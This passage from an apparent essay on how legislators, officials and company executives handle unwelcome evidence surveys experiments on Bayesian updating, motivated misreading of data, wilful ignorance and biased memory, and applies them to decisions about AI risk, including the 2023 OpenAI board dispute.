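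An experiment in New Mexico suggests that American legislators can also respond to polling on a decision they face. As Kalla recounts, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled voters in 2008 about a one-off tax rebate that the state legislature was considering in a special session. They sent the results to some legislators, who then voted more in line with their constituents than the others did. The polling covered a single, little-known measure, on which legislators probably had few fixed commitments.

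The Brazilian mayors' behavior is not good evidence of how officials treat unwelcome information. Mayors could expect good news from a session advertised as a way to raise more tax revenue. The bids for study results are better evidence, because an official could not know in advance whether a study would support his view. But mayors had not publicly staked their careers on early childhood education.

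A minister who is offered a report on AI risk after asking for help with a rule she must write next month is in much the same position as a mayor looking for revenue. If she has instead spent two years telling the public that the risks are exaggerated, or that they are urgent, an emailed report that might contradict her is more like the American polling.

### How often reports go unread

Doemeland and Trevino (2014), in *Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?*, traced downloads of 1,611 reports on economic policy and technical advice that the World Bank issued in its 2008 to 2012 financial years. Nobody had downloaded 517 of them, or 32 per cent, from the bank's main public database. Thirteen per cent had at least 250 downloads, and 25 reports had more than 1,000.

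Some of the 517 reports with no downloads were still new. Among reports from the 2012 financial year, 41 per cent had no downloads, compared with 29 per cent of those from 2008. But reports get most of their downloads early, averaging 1.6 a day in their first year and 0.6 a day in their second, so many of the 517 were unlikely to find a large audience later.

The World Bank objected when newspapers and social media users took the figures to mean that nobody reads its reports. In *Of report downloads and impact*, a member of its staff pointed out that the governments that commissioned the reports had received them directly, often by email or on paper. Many reports dealt with narrow technical questions and were not meant for a wide audience, and the study counted downloads from only one of the bank's databases.

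These objections are fair, but they show only that the reports were delivered. The bank's evidence that officials read and used them comes from a survey of its government clients. Of the projects with an answer, 77 per cent had led to a change in policies, regulations or institutions. Doemeland and Trevino note that the bank had answers to that question for only 113 of 210 projects, and that the leaders of the teams that wrote the reports could choose the respondents. If none of the other 97 projects had changed anything, the share would fall to about 41 per cent.

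In 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave member countries similar figures while presenting a review of the organisation's efficiency. The top 5 per cent of UN reports were downloaded more than 5,500 times, while one in five had fewer than 1,000 downloads, according to Reuters' *UN report finds United Nations reports are not widely read*. At the World Bank, 1,000 downloads would have put a report among the most popular. The two organisations reach different audiences and may count downloads differently, so there is no common standard for a widely read report.

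Guterres blamed the volume of work. GDN Online reports that the UN's central staff had produced 1,100 reports in a year, 20 per cent more than in 1990, and that the UN system had supported 27,000 meetings. An official would need to open about three reports a day to keep up. Guterres also warned that people who download a report do not necessarily read it.

Neither organisation's figures can show that officials avoid unwelcome reports, because they don't identify who downloaded a report or separate reports by whether the governments concerned welcomed the conclusions. They do provide a baseline. If a third of ordinary policy reports get no downloads, then few downloads of a government's AI risk assessment are no reason to conclude that people avoided it because of its subject.

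### The Iraq estimate

A low opening rate is harder to excuse when a document was written for known readers who are deciding whether to go to war. In October 2002, days before Congress voted on whether to authorise an invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies gave it a classified 92-page estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The estimate concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but it also included State Department analysts' doubts about the nuclear claim.

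Dana Priest reported in the Washington Post in April 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond the five-page summary. Her sources were unnamed congressional aides who guarded the classified copies and gave the count from memory. The count does not measure what senators learned from the summary or from spoken briefings.

The Senate approved the war by 77 votes to 23. If only six senators read the full estimate, at least 17 of the 23 opponents didn't read it, though they had good reason to look for doubts about the case for war. They might have disliked the estimate's main conclusions, but anyone preparing to argue against the war needed to know what those conclusions were based on. Some supporters may have avoided the estimate because they didn't want to read the doubts in it, but that wouldn't explain why so many opponents didn't read it either.

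The effort required probably explains more. Senators could read the full text only in a secure room. Senator Jay Rockefeller told Priest that it was hard to get away from the office to do so and that the material was dense. Most senators may have thought a five-page summary and a briefing were enough. The most sensitive evidence about what AI models can do, such as whether they can help make weapons, may also be classified or confidential. Leaders who have to visit a secure room to read it are less likely to do so, whether or not it contradicts their views.

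### What each party cites

Opening rates reveal little about which reports politicians choose, but citations show what research ends up in the documents that politicians and their advisers produce. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (*Science*, 2025), Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang linked hundreds of thousands of documents from congressional committees and think tanks to the scientific papers they cite.

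Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were about 1.8 times as likely to cite research as those from Republican-controlled committees. Left-leaning think tanks were about five times as likely to cite research as right-leaning ones. Only around 5 or 6 per cent of the research cited appeared in documents from both sides.

This pattern could come from selective exposure or from distrust. The same study's survey of people working in politics found that Democrats trusted scientists much more than Republicans did, so some Republicans may have skipped research because they expected it to be unreliable. The parties also work on different problems, and a committee on farming has little reason to cite papers on policing. Even two committees working on the same bill might read the same studies and cite only the ones that help their case, so a missing citation doesn't show that nobody read the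 paper.

If research on AI divides in the same way, a legislator whose staff and allied think tanks choose her reading could receive a well-referenced memo on every AI bill and never see the studies her opponents rely on. A researcher would have to give her those studies to find out whether she would read them. Attendance at briefings on AI risk is only a rough version of that test.

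## How officials weigh unwelcome evidence after reading it

A legislator who reads her opponents' studies still has to decide how far they should change her mind. Where the belief is an estimate, such as how many percentage points a programme will add to school enrolment, Bayes' rule makes the new estimate a weighted average of the old one and the study's result:

new mean = old mean + k × (signal − old mean)

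k = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + signal variance)

The signal is the study's result, and k is the weight the reader should give it, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it outright). Variance measures the uncertainty in the reader's own estimate and in the study's result. The reader should move further towards the result when she is less sure of her own estimate or the study is more precise. The Brazilian officials who gave a study a third of the weight were treating its result as if it had twice the variance of their own estimate.

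Suppose an official expects a programme to raise enrolment by 3 points, and the variances of his prior and of a new study's estimate are both 1, so that k, the weight he should give the study, is 0.5. A study that finds a gain of 1 point should lower his estimate to 2, and a study that finds a gain of 5 points should raise it to 4.

An optimistic official reads each result as better than it is, by an amount that economists write as γ (gamma). If γ is 0.5, he reads a disappointing result of 1 as 1.5 and a pleasing result of 5 as 5.5. Averaging each with his initial estimate of 3, he lowers the estimate to 2.25 after the bad news or raises it to 4.25 after the good news. The good news moves him by 1.25 points and the equally surprising bad news by only 0.75. A stubborn official would move too little in both directions, so an experimenter can tell the two apart by giving people good and bad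 news of the same size.

### Larger updates on good news

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) ran that experiment with 400 people who work on development programmes. About a fifth were policymakers, by which they mean programme officers, evaluation specialists and mid-level ministry staff in national governments. Another two-fifths were operational staff at aid agencies, and the rest were researchers.

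The team interviewed 180 of them at week-long workshops on programme evaluation run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, and the others by video call or near the cafeterias of the two banks' headquarters. Only about a third of eligible workshop attendees took part (the paper gives both 31 and 37 per cent), mainly because interviewers could work only during breaks. Of the past attendees the team emailed, 10 per cent took part. People who attend such workshops are probably keener on evidence than most officials, but they are the kind of staff who brief ministers, so their misreadings can reach ministers too.

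An interviewer asked each participant to consider imaginary programmes of cash payments and school meals in a place where 90 per cent of children were already enrolled. Participants used sliders to assign probabilities to the possible effects, which recorded their best estimate and how sure they were. The interviewer then showed them bar charts of two invented study results. One result was two points above or below the participant's own estimate. Some charts included a wide confidence interval (the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well), some a narrow one and some none. Participants then set the sliders again.

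The odds that a participant gave the new results more than half the weight were about twice as high after good news as after bad news. The average weight was 0.17 higher after good news, but this difference fell to 0.08, small enough to be chance, when the team kept only the people who had moved towards the new results without overshooting them.

The median participant read results as 0.23 points better than they were. The figure was 0.52 for policymakers, almost the same as for the optimist in the example above, compared with 0.22 for aid agency staff and 0.18 for researchers. Vivalt and Coville found no statistically significant difference in bias between the groups, but with only about 80 policymakers in the sample, they could have missed a real one.

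Policymakers and researchers clearly differed in what they believed at the start. Policymakers expected larger effects and were surer of them, despite knowing less about the programmes. Their expectations were spread much like the results of 36 real studies of cash transfers, so they were not obviously wrong, but each policymaker was surer of his own figure than that spread would seem to justify. The two groups responded to new evidence in similar ways, so Vivalt and Coville suspect that their starting beliefs differed because they had seen different evidence in the past. A minister and a safety researcher who disagree about AI could also have seen different evidence.

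### Too much confidence in rough results

People can also err by ignoring how precise a study is. If the official's prior has a variance of 1 and a study's result has a variance of 2, the result deserves a third of the weight. The median participant treated the variance of a result as about 1 lower than it was, which would lead the official to give this one half the weight. If the study found 5 points, he would move from 3 to 4 instead of to 3.67.

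The evidence for this error is weaker than the evidence for optimism. Vivalt and Coville compared people who saw wide intervals with people who saw narrow ones, and only one of their three analyses showed a difference that was unlikely to be due to chance.

They then simulated how both errors would affect someone who read six studies, a typical number for a topic in development economics. The reader would end up expecting a gain of 4.5 points, where a perfect Bayesian would expect 4.1. He would also be 95 per cent sure that the answer lay within a range 2.2 points wide, which is 31 per cent narrower than the Bayesian's 3.2-point range. In the simulation, the errors persisted even as the number of studies approached 50. Vivalt and Coville caution that the exact figures depend on the starting beliefs and on what the studies find.

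Participants did give some weight to precision. In another part of the experiment, 308 of them divided a small sum of real money among cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the team would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wide intervals allocated 8.4 percentage points less of the money to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to research.

The way precision is expressed also matters. In a follow-up, Vivalt and Coville gave online workers tokens they could use to buy a study's result before guessing a programme's effect for a bonus. The study's precision varied between offers, and the team described the same precision in three ways.

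| How the offer described precision | Tokens bid for the most precise study | Tokens bid for the least precise study |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | 22.4 | 17.4 |
| Equivalent 99% confidence interval | 24.0 | 18.5 |
| Equivalent sample size | 25.9 | 14.6 |
| What a Bayesian would have bid | 39.8 | 4.9 |

The workers paid more for a 99 per cent interval than for a 95 per cent one, although both contained the same information. Seeing sample sizes moved their bids somewhat closer to the Bayesian's. The workers were not officials, and the figures describe only the unusually careful one in ten who passed the attention checks.

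With the workshop and headquarters participants, Vivalt and Coville tried adding detail instead. In an exercise about estimating temperatures, participants gave new figures more weight when they saw the range covering the middle half of the data as well as a confidence interval. This is useful if an audience might ignore bad news, but they do not claim that the added detail made participants more accurate.

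The sample-size result suggests that a minister might grasp the uncertainty in the laboratory trial of AI and novices better from hearing that only nine of 153 people finished the core tasks than from a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

### Misreading a table when the answer is unwelcome

The invented results in those charts were easy to read. Officials often have to work out for themselves what a set of figures shows. If the answer is unwelcome, they can miss it and so never weigh it.

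Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, surveyed 2,053 staff of the World Bank and 825 of the Department for International Development, which then ran Britain's foreign aid. Most of them saw figures like these, about an unnamed country where some localities had raised the minimum wage:

| | Incomes of the poorest 40% rose | Incomes of the poorest 40% fell |
|---|---|---|
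| Localities that raised the minimum wage | 223 | 75 |
| Localities that did not | 107 | 21 |

Incomes rose in 75 per cent of the localities that raised the minimum wage and in 84 per cent of those that did not, so the table is evidence against the claim that the increase helped. Anyone who looks only at the top row, or only at the first column, will conclude the opposite. Half of these participants saw the table with its column labels swapped, which reversed the correct answer. A fifth of the whole sample saw the same numbers presented as results from a skin cream trial.

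Sixty-five per cent answered the skin cream question correctly, but only 45 per cent did so on the minimum wage question, which is worse than chance. The minimum wage question also described a more complicated study, so the gap alone doesn't prove that politics distorted anyone's reading.

A better test uses the participants' own politics, which they recorded on a ten-point scale from wanting more equal incomes to wanting larger differences as a reward for effort. People at the egalitarian end were 6.3 percentage points less likely than people in the middle to read the table correctly when it showed incomes falling. People at the other end were 7.2 points less likely when it showed incomes rising. Banuri and colleagues found no such pattern for the skin cream, but this check is rough because fewer than 500 people answered that version. Ideology evidently mattered, but these effects are much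 smaller than the 20-point gap between the two topics. Staff with economics degrees did better on both.

Elected politicians showed a stronger pattern. In November 2014, a research team emailed a survey to all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors, whose decisions include whether to contract out local services, and 954 answered. The councillors gave their views on public and private provision, and later saw a table of invented figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools. The table showed only raw counts, so the councillors had to work out that 84 per cent of parents were satisfied with one school and 75 per cent with the other.

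When the schools were labelled "A" and "B", about three-quarters of councillors picked the better one, whatever their politics. Their answers depended heavily on their politics when the labels were "public" and "private". Across this experiment and a matching one on road maintenance, between 84 and 98 per cent of the councillors whose views the correct answer most supported got it right, against 38 to 61 per cent of those whose views it most contradicted. The link with politics was statistically reliable in three of the four comparisons. Danish citizens made similar mistakes, so experience in office had not made the politicians less prone to them.

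Some of this may have been reasonable. If the question is which kind of school is better, a councillor who has seen many good public schools could sensibly give that experience more weight than one table. But the instructions were to judge only by the figures in the table. The survey also had no "don't know" option, so councillors who gave up on the arithmetic had to guess, and may have guessed in line with their politics.

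In a third experiment, councillors saw success rates for patients recovering from one, three or five types of injury, with the same provider about eight percentage points ahead on every one. Where the private provider was ahead, the gap in accuracy between the councillors who most welcomed that answer and those who least did grew from 28 percentage points with one set of figures to 50 with five. Accuracy rose among those who liked the answer and hardly changed among those who did not. The gap also widened where the public provider was ahead, but that increase could have been chance. The team had expected more evidence to make the right answer harder to miss. Requiring councillors to justify their answers did not help either, and in a related experiment it made Danish councillors rely more on their political views.

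A politician can also read the figures correctly but change which goal matters more. Left-leaning Danish politicians normally ranked pupils' well-being above academic results as a goal for schools. When researchers showed them that public schools did better academically, they ranked academic results above well-being.

### Whether discussion helps

Banuri and colleagues tested one remedy at an annual retreat for the British department's economists. In the morning, 81 of them answered the minimum wage question alone. In the afternoon, 39 pairs answered it again after talking it over, and accuracy rose by 12 per cent.

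Since nobody answered twice without a discussion, some of the improvement may have come from having a second attempt. Pairs can also do better than individuals without anyone becoming less partisan. If half of all individuals see the right answer and anyone who sees it can convince a partner, three-quarters of randomly matched pairs will get it right.

Discussion did not reduce another error, which was letting a question's wording change the answer. In the main survey, staff chose between two treatments for a disease expected to infect 12,000 people. One would certainly save 4,000, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Only 22 per cent chose the gamble when the question described lives saved, but 65 per cent did when it described the same outcomes as deaths. The two versions were not perfectly equivalent, because the wording about lives saved left open whether everyone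 else would die. At the retreat, pairs were as susceptible to the wording as individuals had been. Banuri and colleagues suggest that talking helps when one person can show another the right answer, as with the table, but can't settle how much risk to take.

Much of the disagreement over AI risk falls between questions where officials can check each other's answers, such as how to read a trial's results, and questions they can't settle by calculation, such as how much danger to accept.

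### Doubting the people who disagree

Officials can also read a message correctly but give it little weight because they decide its writer doesn't know enough. Butler and Dynes (*How Politicians Discount the Opinions of Constituents with Whom They Disagree*, 2015) asked American state legislators and municipal officials to assess a letter that a constituent had supposedly written to a politician. A random half read a letter that agreed with their position on an issue, and the other half read one that opposed it.

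Officials who read a letter that opposed their view were less likely to think that the writer understood the complexities of the issue or felt strongly about it. They were also more likely to suspect that the letter was a form letter from an interest group. Butler and Dynes found that officials judged people who disagreed with them as less informed, whether or not the issue divided the parties.

These officials were assigning the signal a higher variance, which lowers its weight in the updating formula. Someone who is sure of his view has some reason to do this, as did the official judging an unfamiliar institute. There seems to be less reason to infer from disagreement that the writer has weak feelings. In a separate experiment, ordinary American adults who first had to explain their own position discounted opposing opinions much more, so leaders who defend their positions in public may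 do the same.

An official can judge a research report's methods separately from its conclusion, whereas the reader of a letter of opinion must rely mostly on the writer's competence. Officials do not always use the criteria that researchers would choose. Nakajima (2021) offered American state and local education officials a choice of studies and found that they preferred larger studies and those from places like their own. They did not prefer experiments to observational studies, although experiments are usually better at isolating a cause.

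*Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024) reports a similar exercise with the two development banks. Policymakers would accept a programme with an estimated effect on enrolment 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended it, a difference larger than the whole effect of most programmes. They would accept an effect 6.4 points smaller if the estimate came from a formal evaluation in their own country.

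Local evidence deserves extra weight where local conditions change the result, as they often do in schooling. Local conditions matter less to whether an AI model can help a novice grow cells, so a minister has less reason to discount a laboratory trial of that question because a foreign institute ran it. She has more reason to discount foreign evidence if the question is how her own country's laboratories or hospitals would cope with misuse.

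### Whether unwelcome evidence backfires

A reader who discounts unwelcome evidence changes her view only a little. A stronger claim is that such evidence backfires, making people surer of their original view (a negative k). If that were common, briefing officials on AI risk could be worse than not briefing them. The idea owes much to the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, who reported in 2010 that correcting certain false political beliefs strengthened them among the people most inclined to hold them.

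Larger studies have mostly failed to find the backfire effect. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock, in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), gave Americans evidence on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty in three large survey experiments. On average, people shifted their views towards the evidence even when it contradicted them. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 Americans and found no reliable backfire.

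Officials appear to respond in much the same way as those members of the public, even though officials have voting records to defend. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, presented American local and state policymakers with established expert findings on three policy debates, chosen so that the findings challenged Republicans on some and Democrats on others. Policymakers shifted both their beliefs and their policy preferences towards the evidence, whichever side it favoured. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues, in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, later reproduced the published results almost perfectly. This supports the original analysis, but it can't show whether other officials would respond the same way.

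Daniel Bergan and three colleagues went further by varying the quality of the evidence in a survey of 232 elected local officials in the United States, as they explain in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*. The survey covered four policies: cash assistance and rent control, which appeal more to liberals, and a crime-reduction strategy and laws that widen the right to self-defence, which appeal more to conservatives. Strong evidence, from several studies with large samples, raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence, such as a news story about one small programme, barely changed it.

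Ideology still affected how these officials rated what they read. Compared with liberals, conservatives found even the strong evidence on cash assistance less persuasive and were more inclined to find weak evidence on rent control convincing. The team also notes that partisan pressure may be stronger on issues with a higher national profile, which AI increasingly has.

The American results look more hopeful than the Danish ones, probably because the tasks differed. The Danish councillors had to work out the answer from raw counts, which left room for their politics to influence it, while the American officials received the finding in words. The American results don't rule out bias, though. Two groups can both shift their views towards the evidence while the group that dislikes it shifts less, and even if they shift equally, they still disagree as much as before.

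Some answers in the development experiment look like backfire. Only 55 per cent of the weights that Vivalt and Coville calculated fell between 0 and 1, and some of the rest were negative. But the researchers could not distinguish people who had reacted against the evidence from people who had misused the sliders or misunderstood the exercise. An official who reads an unwelcome report on AI is more likely to change their view too little than to change it in the wrong direction.

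### When bad news carries more weight

Development officials leaned towards good news, but not everyone does. In *How People Update Beliefs About Climate Change* (2017), Cass Sunstein and colleagues asked Americans how much they expected temperatures to rise by 2100, then told some that scientists had revised their forecasts down and others that scientists had revised them up. People who doubted human-caused climate change changed their estimates more after the good news, while people who firmly believed in it changed theirs more after the bad news.

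The grim forecast was bad news about the planet, but it supported what the believers already thought. They may also have found it more credible. Someone who thinks a rise of 6 degrees Fahrenheit is most likely, 10 quite possible, and 2 almost impossible has good reason to take a forecast above 6 more seriously than one equally far below it. A single best estimate can't show this lopsided belief, so the sliders in the development experiment are a better instrument. An experiment comparing leaders who are worried about AI with those who aren't would need something similar.

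The participants in the climate study were ordinary Americans, but climate change resembles AI risk more closely than school enrolment does, because both are contested dangers of uncertain size. If leaders respond to evidence as those participants did, balanced evidence could push their views apart. Suppose two ministers both rate the danger from AI at 3 on a ten-point scale, and give that rating the same weight as each report they read. Both then read one report that puts the danger at 1 and another that puts it at 5. An unbiased reader would stay at 3. A minister who reads each report as half a point more alarming than it is would finish at 3.33, and one who reads each as half a point more reassuring would finish at 2.67. As they read more such pairs of reports, the gap between them would approach one point.

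## What executives learn about risk, avoid learning and forget

Employees at an AI company run tests, investigate accidents and decide which results to report to executives. They can withhold bad results. Executives can also decline to order tests that would produce bad results, or forget results they once knew. Researchers have studied all three problems, though mostly in shops, a mobile phone company and laboratory games rather than at AI companies.

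### Bad news that employees keep to themselves

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in industries such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Eighty-five per cent said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. Many feared being seen as troublemakers, and some thought that speaking up would change nothing. The sample is too small to give a general rate, and the figure would include anyone who had felt this way even once in their career.

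*Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (2016), by Timo Vuori and Quy Huy, describes how this kind of silence misled top managers at Nokia from 2005 to 2010, when the company lost its lead in smartphones. The study draws on interviews with 76 managers, engineers and outside experts. Top managers were afraid of competitors and shareholders, so they pressed their subordinates for fast results. Middle managers were afraid of their superiors and kept bad news from them, so top managers thought the company's technology was better than it was.

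The interviews took place after Nokia's decline, when everyone knew the outcome and had a reason to blame someone else. The bad news was also about Nokia's ability to compete, not danger to the public. AI companies face similar pressure from competitors, but some employ people specifically to look for dangers, and those people have less to fear from reporting one.

Even mild reluctance to pass on worrying results adds up when a result goes through several people. Suppose four people in turn handle every test result before it reaches the chief executive, and each passes on 95 per cent of reassuring results and 80 per cent of worrying ones. With these invented numbers, the chief executive would see about 81 per cent of the reassuring results and 41 per cent of the worrying ones.

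Reassuring results that arrive: 0.95⁴ = 81 per cent

Worrying results that arrive: 0.80⁴ = 41 per cent

If the testers found equal numbers of reassuring and worrying results, the executive would hear two reassuring results for every worrying one, although nobody held back more than a fifth of the bad news. She could read every report and weigh it perfectly and still be too confident. If the testers reported to her through only one person, the ratio would fall to about 1.2 to one.

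### What OpenAI's board knew before November 2023

The same problem can arise between a chief executive and the board. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, gave her account on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. According to Toner, he also repeatedly gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it practically impossible for them to know how well those processes worked. She said two executives described their own experiences with Altman to the board in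 October 2023.

Bret Taylor, who became chairman after the dismissal, replied that he was disappointed Toner kept returning to these issues. He pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI said the firm had examined more than 30,000 documents and found a breakdown in trust, but no conduct that required Altman's removal. Taylor and another director, Larry Summers, later wrote in *The Economist* that ChatGPT had begun as a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months.

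These replies concern why the board acted and how important the release seemed at the time, but they don't show that the directors knew about the release beforehand or that what they heard about safety was accurate. Toner has reason to defend the dismissal, and Taylor and Summers have reason to defend the company. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot check its findings against Toner's account. If Toner is right, the information never reached the directors, so they did not avoid it.

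### Choosing not to know

An executive can also choose to avoid information. Economists study this choice with a game that Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) introduced in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. A participant chose between option A, which paid her $6, and option B, which paid her $5. Her choice also determined what a stranger received. The game had two equally likely versions.

| | Interests conflict | Interests agree |
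|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 for her, $1 for the stranger | $6 for her, $5 for the stranger |
| Option B | $5 for her, $5 for the stranger | $5 for her, $1 for the stranger |

Participants didn't know which version of the game they were playing, but could find out free of charge by clicking a button. Forty-four per cent made their choice without clicking.

If she doesn't look, the stranger receives $3 on average whichever option she picks, so she can tell herself that taking the $6 harms nobody. If she looks and then picks whichever option gives the stranger $5, the stranger gains $2 on average, and it costs her $1 half the time, or 50 cents on average. In a separate group who could see from the start that their interests conflicted with the stranger's, about three-quarters gave up the dollar. Some people were evidently willing to be fair if they knew the facts but preferred not to learn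 them.

*Ignorance by Choice*, a meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues (2023), covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this type. Forty per cent of participants avoided information about how their actions would affect others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. In *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) report that the share of participants who avoided the information ranged from 16 to 73 per cent across 14 published articles that used the original game.

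Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room: Illusory preference for fairness?*, obtained the same result with a double-blind design, which hides each person's choices from the experimenters. This suggests that participants did not stay ignorant just to look better to the researchers. It fits the explanation Vu and colleagues favour, that people use ignorance as an excuse to be selfish while still thinking well of themselves.

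Inattention could also explain some of these choices. In the original game, participants who did nothing stayed ignorant. Grossman and Hua describe an experiment in which far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose whether to know, and fewer still when they were shown the information unless they declined it. However, laziness alone can't explain the ignorance, because people readily clicked to reveal the information when not knowing no longer gave them an excuse to be selfish. Grossman and Hua conclude that inattention and limited memory may account for a sizeable part of the ignorance, but not all of it.

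Most participants in these games were students or online workers dividing a few dollars, whereas an executive has colleagues, lawyers and investors watching her. Being watched doesn't always make people more willing to seek information, since in some experiments ignorance protected people from blame. Time pressure also made people more likely to stay ignorant, and AI companies often hurry to release a model before their rivals do.

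An executive who wants to stay ignorant of a model's dangerous abilities has to cancel a test if her company tests every model before release by default, but can do nothing if it tests only on request. The games suggest that testing by default would leave fewer executives uninformed, but they cannot show how many fewer.

### When the law rewards ignorance

Legal liability can give companies a financial reason not to learn about risks. An American judge can award up to three times the ordinary damages against a company that deliberately infringed a patent. Mark Lemley, a law professor, wrote in *Ignoring Patents* (2008) that lawyers regularly advise technology companies not to read patents if they can avoid it. Similarly, in many American states a jury can award extra damages against a manufacturer that knew of a danger and disregarded it, and the company's own test report may be the best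 evidence that it knew.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a 20 per cent chance of containing a dangerous flaw. A free test would reveal the flaw, and repairing it would cost the company $30 million. If the company releases a flawed model, it expects to pay $20 million in damages if it didn't know about the flaw and $100 million if it did. Its average costs are:

Release without testing: 0.2 × $20 million = $4 million

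Test and repair any flaw: 0.2 × $30 million = $6 million

Test and release regardless: 0.2 × $100 million = $20 million

Skipping the test saves the company $2 million, even though the test is free. If a flawed model would do $100 million of harm to the public, skipping the test also exposes other people to an average loss of $20 million.

Courts limit this strategy by treating some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In the 2011 patent case *Global-Tech v. SEB*, the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to have believed that a fact was highly probable and to have taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. An executive who considered a flaw unlikely and never ordered a test meets neither condition.

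Directors' duty of oversight gives them a stronger incentive to learn about risks. Under the law of Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, directors can be personally liable if they make no attempt to set up a system for reporting risks to the board, or if they have one but consciously ignore its reports. The duty comes from a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark, and Delaware's supreme court confirmed it in 2006. In 2023 a Delaware judge ruled in a case about McDonald's that senior executives have an oversight duty too.

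The court applied the duty to a safety failure in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Three people had died after eating Blue Bell ice cream contaminated with listeria bacteria. A shareholder alleged that managers had received repeated warnings of contamination, but that the board had no food safety committee and no rule requiring managers to report such warnings. The court allowed the lawsuit to proceed, noting that food safety was central to an ice cream company's business.

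In the invented example, suppose the duty of oversight added an average of $15 million to the cost of releasing a flawed model without testing it. Releasing without a test would then cost 0.2 × $35 million, or $7 million, so testing would become the cheaper choice.

Directors are liable only if they act in bad faith, and shareholders rarely win these cases. A board that sets up a reporting system, reads the reports and honestly misjudges them has not broken the duty. The law therefore gives directors a reason to receive and read warnings, but little reason to weigh them well. Delaware courts have also been reluctant to extend the duty from breaches of the law to ordinary business risks. In 2009 a judge dismissed such claims against Citigroup's directors over losses on subprime mortgages. Much of the risk from AI could be neither a breach of the law nor an ordinary business risk, because a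 model can be dangerous without its developer breaking any law.

The duty can also discourage people from keeping records. A written warning in the board's files helps a shareholder prove that the directors ignored a danger, so a cautious lawyer may prefer that managers warn the board in person. The directors would then know about the danger but would later have to rely on memory.

### How managers misremember poor results

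Those memories may not be reliable, judging by an experiment at a chain of food and drink shops. In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) studied managers who each ran a shop and competed in a quarterly company-wide ranking. The ranking took account of profits, sales growth, customer service and a senior manager's assessment, and it set the managers' bonuses, typically about 22 per cent of basic pay for the quarter. After each quarter, every manager received the full ranking and discussed the results with a senior manager.

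At the managers' regular meetings in late 2015, the researchers asked 239 of them to recall their rank for the second quarter, which they had learned roughly two months earlier. The researchers offered $1.50 for an answer within ten places of the actual rank. Managers sat behind dividers and could not check their phones, and the researchers promised not to show their answers to the company.

In a chain of about 300 shops, 56 per cent of managers remembered a rank more than ten places better than their real one, and 24 per cent remembered one more than ten places worse. On average, managers remembered ranking more than 30 places better than they had. The best performers recalled their ranks accurately, and lower-ranked managers made most of the errors.

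Managers in the middle of the ranking made mostly flattering mistakes, even though they had more room to err downwards than those near the bottom. Huffman and colleagues also tested whether weaker managers simply had worse memories. After they accounted for each manager's results in other quarters, a poor result in the second quarter still predicted an inaccurate memory of it.

The researchers also asked managers to predict which fifth of that quarter's ranking they would finish in, and paid about $22 for a correct answer. Forty-seven per cent predicted a better fifth than they achieved, and 17 per cent predicted a worse one. Because a reasonable prediction can still turn out wrong, the team compared 77 experienced managers' predictions with those of a statistical model based on their past results. Forty-eight per cent of the managers were more optimistic than the model and 21 per cent were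 less so. Those who misremembered their second-quarter result as better than it was were about 20 percentage points more likely to be too optimistic, although the small sample makes this estimate imprecise.

Experience did not improve managers' predictions. About 35 per cent predicted the correct fifth, whether or not they had been with the company for two years. If executives respond to feedback in the same way, a long series of test results may not correct a mistaken view of a model's safety.

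These results show that flattering memories and optimism are correlated, but not that one causes the other. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2020) ran an experiment on how students remember good and bad news. The students took an intelligence test in groups of ten, then each learned whether they had ranked above or below three other members of their group. Because those three were chosen at random, students of equal ability could receive different news.

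In Zimmermann's study, both good and bad news initially changed what students believed about their performance. A month later, the good news still affected their beliefs, but the effect of the bad news had faded. A test on the first day would have missed this fading. Students were also worse at recalling bad news than good. The bias shrank when they had more to gain from being accurate.

Fernbach and Walters (2021) found a similar pattern in three studies of about 900 investors, mostly men, recruited online. The investors remembered their past returns as better than they had been and were overconfident about future ones. The economist John Conlon suggests that people go over their good experiences more often, which makes them easier to recall later, so memories can become distorted without anyone wanting them to be. If he is right, an executive could correct much of the bias by reviewing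 bad results as often as good ones. But the shop managers had already discussed their poor results with a superior, so a single review is evidently not enough.

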